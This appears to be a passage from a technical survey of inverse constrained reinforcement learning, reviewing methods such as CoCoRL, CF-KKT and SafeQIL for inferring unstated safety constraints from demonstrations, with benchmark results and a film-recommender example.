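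The method almost never inferred a constraint that did not exist on randomly generated grids where one action in ten sent the traveler in a random direction. To get yes/no bans, the designers converted each penalty into a probability by comparing it with the spread of the rewards. This did about as well as the earlier method on Scobee and Sastry's grid. Across 50 new grids with different layouts, the algorithm learned faster and ended with a higher reward when it started with penalties learned on another grid than when it started from nothing.

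However, the penalty in these tests was 50 points for every violation and 4 for an ordinary step. A traveler would take a twelve-step detour to avoid one violation, so these constraints, though formally soft, were nearly hard in practice. The results provide little evidence about mild norms that people break whenever it is convenient.

Glazier and colleagues also counted only false bans, not missed ones, arguing that demonstrations cannot reveal a forbidden cell in a corner where no sensible path leads. This is a fair way to judge the inference, but it leaves out the risk that an online decision system's reward estimates could change and make the sensible path lead through that corner.

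Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, learn budgets, the soft caps of a constrained MDP. Their example is "do not use more than 3 units of energy", taken as an average over all trips. The method searches for a cost function $c$ and keeps a collection $\Pi$ of all the policies it has found so far. Each round has two parts. The program first finds the policy with the highest reward whose expected total cost $J^{\pi}(c)$ stays within the cap $\epsilon$, and adds it to the collection. It then changes the cost function:

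$$c^* = \arg\max_{c} \; \min_{\pi \in \Pi} J^{\pi}(c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J^{\pi_E}(c) \le \epsilon$$

The new cost function maximizes the lowest cost of any policy in the collection while keeping the expert's policy $\pi_E$ within the cost cap. Eventually every policy that earns more reward than the expert exceeds the cap. Gaurav and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the expert's behavior if no other policy earns the same reward. The version they ran replaces the minimum over policies with a weighted mixture of them, which is easier to compute but loses the guarantee.

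On four small tasks, Gaurav and colleagues recovered the constraint with a mean squared error between 0.02 and 0.08, compared with 0.11 to 0.27 for Anwar and colleagues' method. Gaurav and colleagues acknowledge that the older method may have needed more careful tuning for each task. In highway driving, their learned constraint on speed and distance wrongly flagged fewer of the situations the expert had been in than the older methods did.

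They also expect their method to infer false constraints from experts who perform badly. If a demonstrator earns less than they could out of habit or inattention, the method will probably find some constraint under which this behavior is optimal. For example, if a family never scrolls past the first page of the catalogue, the method could infer a norm against everything on the second.

### When actions have uncertain results

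The probability formula treats a whole trajectory as the demonstrator's choice. If a walker slips on ice and slides down a shortcut, the shortcut was not a choice, and a high reward from it says nothing about what they would permit themselves. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, corrected this by modeling each action separately, using only what the demonstrator knew at the time:

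$$P(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}, \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E\big[V(s')\big], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a \text{ permitted}} e^{Q(s,a)}$$

Here $s'$ is the next state. $Q$ is the immediate reward plus the average value of the possible next states, so a lucky outcome no longer makes the action that led to it look better than it was.

Constraints also have to allow for uncertain results. A person who walks beside a canal accepts a small chance of falling in, so a rule that nobody may ever enter the canal would forbid the path as well. McPherson and colleagues therefore let a constraint cap the probability of landing in a forbidden state. The algorithm sets each cap as low as it can without forbidding an action that appears in the demonstrations. If a demonstrator took a step with a 10% chance of ending in the canal, the cap must be at least 10%. The cap is meant to reflect how much risk the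 demonstrators tolerate.

The test used 100 simulated demonstrations on a grid where each move had a one in ten chance of going astray. The first five constraints the algorithm chose were correct. The sixth was wrong. It lay at the edge of the area the demonstrators had visited, and the algorithm missed true constraints farther out. The gain from each new constraint had already dropped after the fourth, so a stopping rule might have prevented the error. The researchers fixed the risk cap at 25%, so the test does not show whether the method can infer people's tolerance for risk.

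### A common benchmark, with real traffic

Until 2022, research groups mostly tested their methods on tasks they had adapted themselves. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) introduced a shared set of tasks. Five involve simulated robots that must stay on one side of a boundary, although crossing it would earn more reward. In two others, the program drives a car on a highway among vehicles whose movements come from HighD, a collection of German traffic recordings that Liu and colleagues divided into 3,041 scenarios. The hidden constraint is a maximum speed of 40 meters per second (144 km/h) in one driving task and a minimum distance of 20 meters to other cars in the other.

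For these tasks, the researchers trained driving programs with the limits built in and used the trips that complied, rather than trips by the human drivers, as demonstrations. They could not have scored a method's attempt to recover the human drivers' limits, because nobody knows exactly what those limits were. The benchmark therefore tests whether a method can recover a numerical limit in realistic traffic, but does not test whether it can recover what human drivers regard as acceptable.

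The table compares three of the four methods in the benchmark. One adds a learned penalty directly to the reward. Anwar and colleagues' method estimates a single most likely constraint. Liu and colleagues' own method, VICRL, estimates a probability distribution over how permissible each action is, then trains a policy to respect constraints drawn from that distribution. The figures give the share of test runs that broke the true constraint.

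| Task | Penalty in the reward | Single constraint | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Ant | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 73% | 39% |
| Walker | 0% | 19% | 7% |
| Swimmer | 42% | 88% | 59% |
| Highway, speed | 14% | 31% | 24% |
| Highway, distance | 19% | 41% | 31% |

The penalty method drove badly on the highway, although it looks the safest there. Its average reward was −19 with the speed limit and −17 with the distance limit, compared with −0.9 and 4.6 for VICRL. VICRL had the best overall balance of safety and reward, but it still broke the limits in about a quarter to a third of highway runs. These results are poor for limits that each consist of one number, and a program that knew the limits earned more reward. When both limits applied at once, the methods broke them no more often but earned much less reward.

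Liu and colleagues also corrupted the demonstrations by having the experts take random actions until 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories contained a violation. On the half-cheetah task, the learned policies broke the constraint more often as this share rose. Anwar and colleagues' method withstood the corruption best, although it too became much worse at 80%. A neural score can tolerate a few exceptions because each one only shifts an average, whereas a single exception stops Scobee and Sastry's method from inferring a ban. But random violations are easier to handle than the family's exceptions, which have reasons, such as a cousin's visit, and may all shift the average in the same direction.

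A little randomness in the robots' movements sometimes helped two of the methods learn stricter constraints and break the true one less often. Larger disturbances made the results worse.

### Work since 2025

Newer methods have removed several of the older assumptions. MOCI, by Shah and colleagues, does not need a known reward, and the method Zhang and colleagues presented in October 2026 learns without trying unsafe actions. Other methods use the alternating loop for new purposes. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) trains a classifier to separate the states the learner visits from those the expert visits, and uses the classifier to learn a control barrier function, a function used to keep a robot within safe states.

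Another group has stopped trying to recover the constraint. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2025) trains a policy to stay close to the demonstrations while it pursues reward. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, February 2026) introduces their next algorithm, SafeQIL, which is designed to correct a flaw in methods that judge whole trajectories. Those methods multiply the scores of all the steps, so a trajectory of 100 steps, each 95% likely to be safe, scores below 1%. A policy constrained this way may become too cautious to do its task, or it can favor an unsafe trajectory when a high enough reward outweighs the doubt about a step.

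SafeQIL judges one step at a time. A classifier estimates the probability $\phi(s)$ that a state resembles those in the demonstrations, and the algorithm replaces the ordinary reward $r(s,a)$ with

$$\phi(s)\, r(s,a) + \big(1-\phi(s)\big) \log \phi(s)$$

In familiar states, the robot receives almost the ordinary reward. In unfamiliar ones it receives a penalty, which ends as soon as it returns to familiar states, so it can learn to recover from a mistake. SafeQIL also discourages estimating a higher value for an action in an unfamiliar state than the value at the most similar demonstrated state. Otherwise, a few high rewards in unfamiliar states could lead the robot to them.

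For each of four simulated tasks, Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 demonstrations by people using a keyboard. None broke a constraint. The table gives the average reward, then the average cost of violations per episode.

| Task | SafeQIL | VICRL | No constraint | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among obstacles | 5.3 / 34 | 21.9 / 63 | 27.5 / 49 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circle inside a boundary | 27.1 / 29 | 26.3 / 5 | 58.8 / 392 | 24.3 / 0 |
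| Press buttons with a car | −3.8 / 70 | −14.1 / 35 | 19.5 / 299 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push an object with a car | −0.6 / 57 | −9.1 / 56 | 1.5 / 245 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30 to 92% compared with a learner given no information about the constraint, and had a lower cost than Anwar and colleagues' method on every task. VICRL had a lower cost than SafeQIL on three tasks, but the difference was very small on the last, and VICRL's rewards were much lower on the two car tasks. On the obstacle task, VICRL's cost was higher than the unconstrained learner's. Some of these differences are uncertain because each method had only three training runs. SafeQIL's cost on the button-pressing task varied by 73 points around its average of 70.

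The human demonstrators completed both car tasks without a violation, while SafeQIL earned a negative reward on each and still broke the constraints. SafeQIL balances reward and safety better than the methods from 2020 to 2022, but it did not learn the demonstrators' behavior from 40 examples.

SafeQIL also produces no constraint that anyone could inspect, because whatever it has learned about the norm is spread across its value estimates. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm returns a list of bans, so a person can remove the three harmless cells that it banned in the walking experiment. Parents could test a recommender trained with SafeQIL film by film, but they would have no rule to correct.

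## Inferring constraints without trying unsafe actions

Most inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) methods learn a constraint by letting the policy try actions that the demonstrators avoided, then forbidding those actions. These attempts do no harm in a simulator. But a recommender that learned this way with real users would have to show a child horror films to discover that her parents object to them, and no hospital would let a program try out overdoses.

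Peng and Billard's method, which classifies states by their distance from the demonstrated ones, explicitly relies on such violations. It stores every state it has classified as forbidden, because the classifier could otherwise forget areas that the policy no longer visits. In a test with a simulated robot arm and unstated speed limits, the resulting policy broke the limits in 3.5% of steps, compared with 28.1% for Anwar and colleagues' method. In another test, with obstacles in three dimensions, a real arm would have hit the obstacles many times during training. The method found 94% of the forbidden states in that test, but about half of the states it marked as forbidden were harmless.

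A learner that cannot try unsafe actions can infer constraints from safe demonstrations alone, from existing records of poor behavior, or from a model that predicts the results of such actions.

### Mixing safe demonstrations

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, take the most cautious approach. Their method, CoCoRL, uses only the fact that the demonstrated behavior was safe, so the demonstrators may have had quite different goals as long as they all observed the same limits. Maximum likelihood methods, by contrast, need to know the reward because they infer constraints from the higher-reward behavior that demonstrators passed over.

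CoCoRL describes each policy by its expected totals of certain features, such as speeding or frightening scenes:

$$\mathbf{f}(\pi) = E_\pi\!\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbf{f}(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

It assumes that each unknown cost is a weighted sum of these features and has a cap. If two policies both stay under a cap, any mixture of them does too, because its cost is a weighted average of theirs. CoCoRL therefore permits every policy whose totals are a mixture of the totals of the demonstrated policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_k$:

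$$S = \left\{ \pi \;:\; \mathbf{f}(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i\, \mathbf{f}(\pi_i), \quad \lambda_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i = 1 \right\}$$

Suppose the parents have unstated limits on frightening and violent scenes. The films average 8 frightening scenes and 2 violent ones in the months when the mother chooses them, and 2 frightening scenes and 6 violent ones in the father's months. A recommender that follows each parent half the time averages 5 frightening scenes and 4 violent ones, which must be acceptable if the limits are caps on weighted sums of the two counts.

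An average of 8 frightening and 6 violent scenes is outside the safe set, even though the parents have accepted each number separately. They might have a combined limit of 10 scenes, and both demonstrations could stay within it while a total of 14 would exceed it. But with only these two demonstrations, a month with no frightening or violent scenes is also outside the set, because CoCoRL does not assume that less of a feature is safer. The parents would have to demonstrate such a month too.

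Lindner and colleagues prove that every policy in the set respects the true constraints, and that no larger set would be safe in every case compatible with the demonstrations. The safety guarantee holds even if the demonstrators are not good at their tasks. If they are good at their tasks, and their goals cover those the system will later have, the reward lost by staying inside the set eventually falls to zero. This can take a great many demonstrations, because the number of corners of the true safe set may grow very quickly with the number of features.

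The guarantee requires every demonstration to be safe. If the record includes the horror film from the cousin's visit, the film extends the set. The features must also capture the norm, which genres alone would not. The totals must be accurate too. If CoCoRL estimates them from a limited number of recordings, the guarantee allows a small excess over the cap, with a small chance of a larger one.

The same work gives another reason not to turn a cap into a reward. Suppose the parents accept a horror film on at most half of all Fridays, on average, and the recommender meets this cap by tossing a coin each week. A reward function that makes the coin toss optimal must value horror and the alternative equally. Showing horror every Friday is then also optimal, although it breaks the cap. Lindner and colleagues prove that in some constrained MDPs, every reward function that IRL could return has an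 optimal policy that violates the constraints.

The first tests of CoCoRL used 10-by-10 grids with caps on how often a traveler could visit certain cells. CoCoRL always returned safe policies, while none of the IRL methods did. The more realistic test used a driving simulator with a four-way intersection. The simulated drivers differed in whether they were turning left, turning right or going straight, and in their preferences about speed and heading, but all respected the same limits.

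CoCoRL stayed safe on familiar tasks, when it had to go straight after learning only from left and right turns, and when it met very aggressive drivers after learning among very defensive ones. The IRL programs mostly avoided crashes, since crashing also reduced their reward, but ignored speed limits and distances to other cars. Another program reused whichever of the demonstrators' policies best suited the new task. It beat CoCoRL on familiar tasks, but did much worse when it had to go straight and became unsafe among the aggressive drivers. The limits CoCoRL infers apply to the features rather than to particular maneuvers, so they remain valid when other drivers behave differently.

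CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high rewards. When the safe set was small, the search sometimes found no policy inside it, and the car used a default policy that stopped before the intersection and earned no reward. Although CoCoRL infers constraints without exploring, its search for a policy relied heavily on random trials in the simulator, and a car learning on a real road would need some other way to keep those trials safe.

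### Records of poor behavior

CoCoRL cannot distinguish an unsafe choice from one that nobody has demonstrated. *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* (Quan, Xu and Liu, 2024) presents ICSDICE, a method that learns the difference from recorded behavior, without trying any new actions. It uses two fixed datasets, one from experts who respect the constraint and one from policies that may break it. From these it estimates patterns of behavior that would earn more reward than the experts' behavior, and it infers the constraint from those patterns.

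The film service may well have suitable data. If its recommender ignored the parents' norm for a year, its log contains many films the parents would have refused, along with the daughter's ratings. Zhang and colleagues point out that such records can be difficult or dangerous to collect for robots and patients. The log also has to cover the relevant behavior, since a log in which nobody drove fast contains no evidence of a speed limit.

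*Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (Fang, Liu and Gong, 2024) applies ICRL to hospital records without a separate set of bad treatments. It uses MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients, and focuses on sepsis, which doctors treat with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). An existing reinforcement learning program recommended vasopressor doses above 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute in 7.4% of cases, versus 2.3% for doctors. It changed the dose by more than that amount in 21% of cases, versus 2.5% for doctors.

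The records did not mark any treatments as violations, so Fang and colleagues generated examples. They trained a model to imitate the doctors and predict how patients respond, then set its target reward unusually high so that it would produce treatments the doctors would presumably avoid. A second network learned to assign high penalties to these treatments and low penalties to the doctors' own. It uses the patient's history because doctors may treat two patients with the same current measurements differently.

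Nobody knows the true constraint on sepsis treatment, so Fang and colleagues used three substitutes. One was mortality, which rose with the learned cost, and they conclude that the cost reflects the quality of treatment. But the cost also rose with organ failure and blood lactate, which indicate how sick a patient is, so it may partly measure severity of illness.

They also checked whether the program's doses resembled those given to survivors. They selected equal numbers of patients who had survived and died, ranked them by the gap between the program's dose and the doctor's, and calculated the share of survivors in the half with the smaller gaps. An uninformative program would score about 50%. The existing program scored 51.2% on both drugs together, and the best program with the inferred constraint scored 60.0%. The same learner scored 58.9% without a constraint, so the constraint accounted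 for little of the improvement. The measure may also favor low doses. If doctors give the highest doses to the sickest patients, the doses of a program that always recommends a low dose will be closest to those given to patients who were likely to survive anyway.

The third substitute was a set of limits on dangerous doses and sudden changes. With the inferred constraint, the program never exceeded these limits, and its highest vasopressor dose was 0.11. Fang and colleagues do not consider this too conservative, and point out that a handwritten cost function made the program give no vasopressors. But they put typical doses at 0.1 to 0.2, so a maximum of 0.11 suggests that the learned constraint is too strict, at least for patients who need more.

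### Imagined violations

Zhang and colleagues also generate the violations they need, but give a clearer argument for treating them as violations. Their method, CF-KKT ("counterfactual KKT"), is named after the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which an optimal choice under constraints normally satisfies.

A driver in a hurry might keep to 100 km/h on an empty road. An algorithm with a model of the car can predict that pressing the accelerator harder would have saved time, so it can infer a speed limit without anyone having to speed.

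The program first uses the demonstrations to learn how actions change the state. It then takes sequences of 24 demonstrated steps and creates 64 variants of each by adding random noise to the expert's actions. Starting from the same state, it runs the variants and the original actions through the learned model and gives each a score:

$$J = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h r(s_h,a_h) + \gamma^H V(s_H)$$

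Here $H$ is the number of steps, and $V$ estimates the reward still to come after the last one. Without $V$, a variant could score well even if it ended in a state with little reward to come. If a variant scores higher than the expert's actions, the program treats that variant as probably forbidden and trains a constraint network accordingly.

This inference follows from the lemma that a better-rewarded alternative must contain a forbidden step, provided that the expert's trajectory is the best permitted one, the model of the dynamics is exact, and $V$ is the true value of the best permitted continuation. If every step of a higher-scoring variant were permitted, following the variant and then the best permitted continuation would be a permitted trajectory better than the expert's, contradicting the first assumption.

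In practice, the program has to estimate both the dynamics and $V$ from demonstrations that contain no unsafe behavior. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked its selections on five simulated robots against the true constraints, which the program had no access to. Between 92% and 100% of the selected variants contained a violation, depending on the robot. Because the program cannot identify which step is forbidden, it raises the average score of the whole variant. On the one-legged hopper, a quarter of the states in these variants were permitted.

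The variants also do not show where the boundary lies. When Zhang and colleagues trained the network on variants alone, it rejected everything in the recorded data for all five robots. CF-KKT therefore also applies an approximate form of the KKT conditions to the demonstrations. Roughly, if the expert could have gained reward by changing an action, a constraint must have prevented the change, so the action should be near the boundary. The KKT part alone was too permissive on four of the five robots. With both parts, the share of recorded steps the network accepted differed from the correct share by an average of 12 percentage points, compared with 53 for the variants alone and 23 for the KKT part alone.

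Zhang and colleagues compared methods in four simulated mazes with hidden obstacles. They measured overlap by dividing the area shared by the learned and true forbidden regions by the total area covered by either region. CF-KKT's mean overlap was 0.707, compared with 0.425 for ICSDICE, which also had access to 7,000 steps of poorer behavior. For every method, they counted the highest-scoring 15% of each maze as forbidden, so the results measure how well each method located the obstacles, but not whether it would have judged their size correctly.

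They then planned routes with each learned map. The table gives the share of time steps that the traveler spent inside the true forbidden region. It also includes a planner that knew the true map but still cut across some corners of that region.

| Maze | ICSDICE | CF-KKT | True map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 17.4% | 4.2% | 1.8% |
| Wide | 20.0% | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Disk | 14.0% | 8.0% | 0% |
| Zigzag | 20.9% | 9.3% | 6.0% |

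On the five robots, CF-KKT reduced violations by 34.6% to 96.8% compared with ICSDICE. The largest reduction was on a four-legged ant with a speed limit, from 87.5 violations per 1,000 steps to 2.8. The smallest was on a half-cheetah that was not allowed to move too far backward, from 83.0 to 54.3. On three of the robots, including the ant with the speed limit, CF-KKT's safer policies earned less reward.

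CF-KKT inferred these constraints from safe demonstrations alone. To train the final policies, however, Zhang and colleagues added 200,000 recorded steps of poorer behavior, matching the test used for ICSDICE, and removed the steps that violated the learned constraint. The results therefore do not show how well a policy would perform if its designers had no unsafe data at any stage.

If the designers know the form of the limit but not its value, a simpler version can find the value from a single demonstration by solving the KKT conditions. It estimated the half-cheetah's position limit at −2.98, close to the true value of −3.0. For an ant with the same limit, it estimated −2.05. The ant must stay above the limit, so this estimate is too strict. ICSDICE's estimate of −3.99 would have let the ant go almost a full unit too far. Zhang and colleagues link the simpler version's error to the ant's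 demonstrations, which fit the conditions for optimal behavior less well.

CF-KKT also normally assumes the reward is known, while an online decision system has to estimate it. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the exact reward with a network trained to predict it, violations rose roughly two- to sixfold, depending on the robot. A network can predict rewards well overall and still be wrong about which small changes would increase them. Also training the network to match the effects of small changes reduced violations on every robot, but this required the exact reward.

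A recommender's mistaken rating predictions could lead to similar errors. Suppose it wrongly predicts that the daughter would give a documentary five stars, and her parents have chosen a four-star comedy instead. CF-KKT would infer that the documentary is probably forbidden. If the recommender acts on this inference, it will never collect the rating that could correct its prediction.

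## What the demonstrations leave undecided

Suppose that on each of forty evenings the parents choose a ninety-minute comedy that their daughter gives four stars. The catalogue also contains ten films she would give five stars, all of them horror films longer than two hours. No other film in the catalogue is horror or that long. The parents presumably have a reason for passing over these ten films. They may object to horror, or they may just want her in bed by ten, and their choices don't show which.

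A ban on horror, a ban on long films, and a ban on films that are either horror or long all remove the same ten titles, so they explain the forty evenings equally well. In the likelihood formula, a constraint that permits all the demonstrations affects their probability only through $Z(C)$, the sum over everything it permits. The three bans permit the same films, so $Z(C)$ is the same for all of them, and no number of further evenings with this catalogue could distinguish them. In statistical terms, the constraint is not identifiable. The choice between the bans starts to matter when the service adds a short horror film or a long comedy.

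Options that nobody wants cause a similar problem. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe the whole set of cost functions that fit an expert's behavior. They use the advantage $A^r(s,a)$, which is the reward gained or lost by taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and then behaving like the expert, compared with behaving like the expert throughout. For a hard constraint, their conditions reduce to

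$$c(s,a) \;\begin{cases} = 0 & \text{if the expert sometimes takes } a \text{ in } s \\ > 0 & \text{if the expert never does, and } A^r(s,a) > 0 \\ = 0 & \text{if the expert never does, and } A^r(s,a) \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The middle line is the usual inference when an expert passes over a better option. The last line is a convention, because the researchers want the smallest constraint that explains the behavior. The parents may also forbid some films that their daughter would give two stars, but their choices provide no evidence about those.

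### Failure and the point of no return

Demonstrators also avoid states that aren't objectionable in themselves but lead to something they object to. Suppose two drivers are each heading toward a wall at 20 meters per second on a road too narrow for turning. A car that slows by $b$ meters per second every second needs $v^2/(2b)$ meters to stop from speed $v$. The driver with good brakes ($b = 8$) needs 25 meters, and the driver with bad brakes ($b = 2$) needs 100. Both object only to hitting the wall. But the driver with bad brakes will never be 60 meters from the wall at full speed, because a crash would then be certain, while the other driver may do this every day.

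Control engineers call the states in which a car has already crashed the failure set, $\mathcal{F}$. The backward reachable tube, $\mathrm{BRT}(\mathcal{F})$, contains those states and all the states from which that car can no longer avoid crashing. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that constraint inference recovers the larger set, the demonstrator's backward reachable tube.

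Their lemma states that the best policy that avoids $\mathcal{F}$ is also the best policy that avoids $\mathrm{BRT}(\mathcal{F})$. The proof has two steps. A policy that never crashes cannot enter the tube, since every path from inside the tube ends in a crash. And a policy that stays out of the tube never crashes, since the tube contains the failure set. The two rules therefore permit exactly the same policies, so the same policy earns the most under both, and safe demonstrations cannot distinguish them. (If wind can push the car, "unavoidable" means that the worst possible wind would cause a crash. A lucky driver could then pass through the tube on a calm day, so the first step assumes the worst wind.)

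The lemma leaves the two sets tied, and a further theorem explains why an algorithm arrives at the tube. The algorithm trains a classifier to distinguish the states that an unconstrained learner visits from those that the expert visits. The best possible classifier gives each state the score

$$\hat{c}(s) = \log \frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)}$$

where $\rho$ is how often each of them visits the state. If the learner acts with some randomness, it visits every state occasionally. An ideal expert who also varies their behavior visits every state outside the tube and none inside it, so the score is infinite exactly in the tube. Real experts leave many safe states unvisited, and those would also get infinite scores. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that full coverage is difficult to guarantee with one task, and they rely on demonstrations from many tasks to approximate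 it.

They tested the result with two simulated cars that had to drive around a circular obstacle while a disturbance pushed them off course. One car could change its speed and direction about twice as much as the other. The researchers collected demonstrations for about 200 combinations of start and goal, inferred a constraint for each car with Kim and colleagues' algorithm, and computed the true tubes separately. Each car's learned constraint resembled its own tube. The less agile car had the larger tube, while the agile car's tube was only slightly larger than the obstacle. Earlier experiments mostly used agile robots, which may be why the difference between tube and obstacle went unnoticed. The evidence comes from one simple type of car, and much of it is a visual comparison of plots.

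The result limits how far a learned constraint transfers. If a car with good brakes used the constraint learned from the car with bad brakes, it would start braking 100 meters from the wall when 25 would do. The constraint learned with good brakes permits full speed at 60 meters, where a car with bad brakes can no longer stop in time. A program driving that car would hit the wall if it only checked whether its present state was permitted. A planner that looked far enough ahead would still brake in time, because every path from full speed at 60 meters leads that car into a forbidden state.

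Like the driver with bad brakes, the parents may avoid a harmless first film because the third is frightening and they know their daughter will insist on seeing the rest of any series she starts. The recommender would then learn to ban the first film, although it might be able to offer that film and withhold the third. Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations under several dynamics and forbidding only the states ruled out by all the resulting constraints, but they have not tested this.

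### Fitting the constraint as part of the reward

Most ICRL algorithms run three searches inside one another: for the constraint, for a weight $\lambda$ that makes violations costly enough, and for the best policy under both. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the search for the weight is unnecessary. The policy only ever responds to the combined reward $r - \lambda c$. If the permitted cost functions include every positive multiple of each one, then $\lambda c$ is itself a permitted cost function, and the algorithm can learn it directly:

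$$\max_{c}\,\max_{\lambda>0}\,\min_{\pi}\; J(\pi_E, r-\lambda c) - J(\pi, r-\lambda c) \;=\; \max_{c}\,\min_{\pi}\; J(\pi_E, r-c) - J(\pi, r-c)$$

Here $J(\pi, f)$ is the expected total of $f$ under policy $\pi$, and $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. The right-hand side is ordinary reward inference, except that part of the reward is already known.

Hugessen and colleagues compared this simpler method with Anwar and colleagues' on the five robot tasks of the 2022 benchmark. A basic version broke the constraints less often. A version with several additions, including a penalty for assigning costs to states the expert had visited, also earned more reward. When 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations for one robot contained violations, both methods still produced policies with violations near zero. But results varied greatly between training runs, and the two methods used different algorithms to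 train their policies, so the simplification may not explain all of the improvement. Hugessen and colleagues do not conclude that reward inference is always better.

In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) theoretically compare folding the constraint into the reward with learning it separately. They find that learning a correction to the reward needs fewer samples, but that the corrected reward may fail to keep the policy safe in a new environment. Transferring a separately learned constraint largely avoids this problem. Their experiments support both findings.

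Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, help to explain how both can be true. They study a learner that knows the constraints and infers the reward. They prove that if the objective includes a term that makes the best policy unique, such as a bonus for varied behavior, the constrained problem has the same solution as an unconstrained one with the reward $r - \xi^* c$, for some penalty $\xi^*$. Without such a term, the constrained solution is still optimal for the modified reward, but other policies may be too. This lack of uniqueness causes the problem in Lindner and colleagues' result, where a reward that makes a weekly coin toss optimal also makes horror every Friday optimal.

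But the right penalty depends on the environment. Suppose the parents accept a frightening film on one evening in five, and the recommender picks each kind of film with probability proportional to $e^{\text{reward}}$. Frightening films earn five stars and comedies four. A penalty of 2.39 on frightening films then produces exactly one in five:

$$\frac{e^{5-2.39}}{e^{5-2.39} + e^{4}} \approx 0.20$$

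If the best comedies leave the catalogue and the remaining ones earn three stars, the same penalty results in a frightening film on 40% of evenings, and keeping to the parents' limit would require a penalty of 3.39. If comedies improve to five stars instead, the share drops to 8%, which is stricter than the parents want. A designer who had learned only the combined reward would not know that anything needed adjusting. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that an inferred reward is guaranteed to carry over to new dynamics and constraints only if it matches the true one up to a constant. They also show that safety constraints can make the demonstrations less informative about the reward.

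Hugessen and colleagues reply that nothing is lost, because designers can separate the learned cost from the combined reward and enforce it as a constraint in the new setting, with a new weight. This works if the task reward is known, so that the learned part contains only the cost. The size of the cost doesn't matter for a hard ban, but for a soft one the designers also need the limit, which they could estimate from the demonstrators' average cost. Hugessen and colleagues did not test transfer. But Kim and colleagues' method does use a separate weight for each task, and they point out that Lindner and colleagues' impossibility result therefore does not apply to it.

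The two sides therefore disagree less than they first appear to. Learning the cost as a term in the reward is a reasonable shortcut as long as the designers keep that term separate and adjust its weight afterward. In an online decision system, they have to adjust it repeatedly.

If the task reward is unknown too, the designers have to decide which part of the behavior counts as the task. In *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (Jang, Song and Park, 2023), they do this by listing the features that the task reward may depend on. In one experiment, a robot had to carry an object on a tray without tilting it more than 15 degrees, and the task reward could depend only on the positions of the tray and the goal. The algorithm infers a total reward from the demonstrations, attributes as much of it as possible to the task, and treats the rest as the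 constraint. In new versions of three simulated tasks, this raised the success rate by up to 72% compared with the next best method.

The list of features settles much of what the demonstrations leave open. If the designers of the film service declared that the task depended only on the daughter's ratings, everything else in the parents' choices would count as a norm. The recommender would then learn that westerns are unacceptable even if the parents avoided them only because they found them boring.

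### Several tasks and better questions

The parents' choices on forty similar evenings cannot show whether they are avoiding horror films or long films, but their choices on different kinds of evening might. On a Saturday, when bedtime does not matter, they might put on a three-hour adventure film.

The maze experiment by Kim and colleagues shows how much this variety can help. When several tasks share one constraint, a state counts as safe if any of the experts visited it. The maze had 100 cells, 36 of which were walls. The table shows how many of the 64 open cells each approach misclassified as walls.

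| Approach | Open cells marked as walls |
|---|---|
| One task | 15 |
| Ten tasks learned separately, then averaged | 16 |
| Ten tasks learned separately, any wall kept | 33 |
| Ten tasks learned together | 0 |

Keeping every wall that any of the ten separate constraints contains adds their errors together.

The result is better than expected from the theory. Kim and colleagues' condition for recovering a constraint exactly requires as many different experts as there are combinations of state and action. A 100-cell maze with four moves per cell would need 400. Every expert would also have to be optimal and go up to the limit, and none could be a mixture of the others. They call this condition too strong for realistic problems and offer a weaker guarantee. If the tasks are drawn at random from some population, a moderate number is enough to find a constraint that works well on average for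 new tasks from the same population. The number grows slowly with the number of candidate constraints, but it quadruples each time designers halve the error they accept. Since the guarantee covers only the average, the constraint may still fail badly on a rare kind of task.

A short list of candidate constraints also reduces the ambiguity, but only if it contains something close to the true constraint. When Kim and colleagues allowed only a simple limit on speed or a straight boundary on position, their algorithm recovered the true limit from one task. After they added noise to the expert's actions, the algorithm no longer recovered the limit exactly, but the resulting policy was as safe as the expert and earned more reward.

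Designers can also choose which situations to learn about. In the algorithms that Yue and colleagues proposed in 2024, the learner moves through an environment it does not know. In each state it reaches, it observes what the expert would do there and where its own action leads. For each state and action, the algorithm keeps an upper bound on the error in the estimated cost. This bound eventually shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of visits:

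$$|c(s,a) - \hat{c}(s,a)| \;\lesssim\; \sigma \sqrt{\frac{\log N(s,a)}{N(s,a)}}$$

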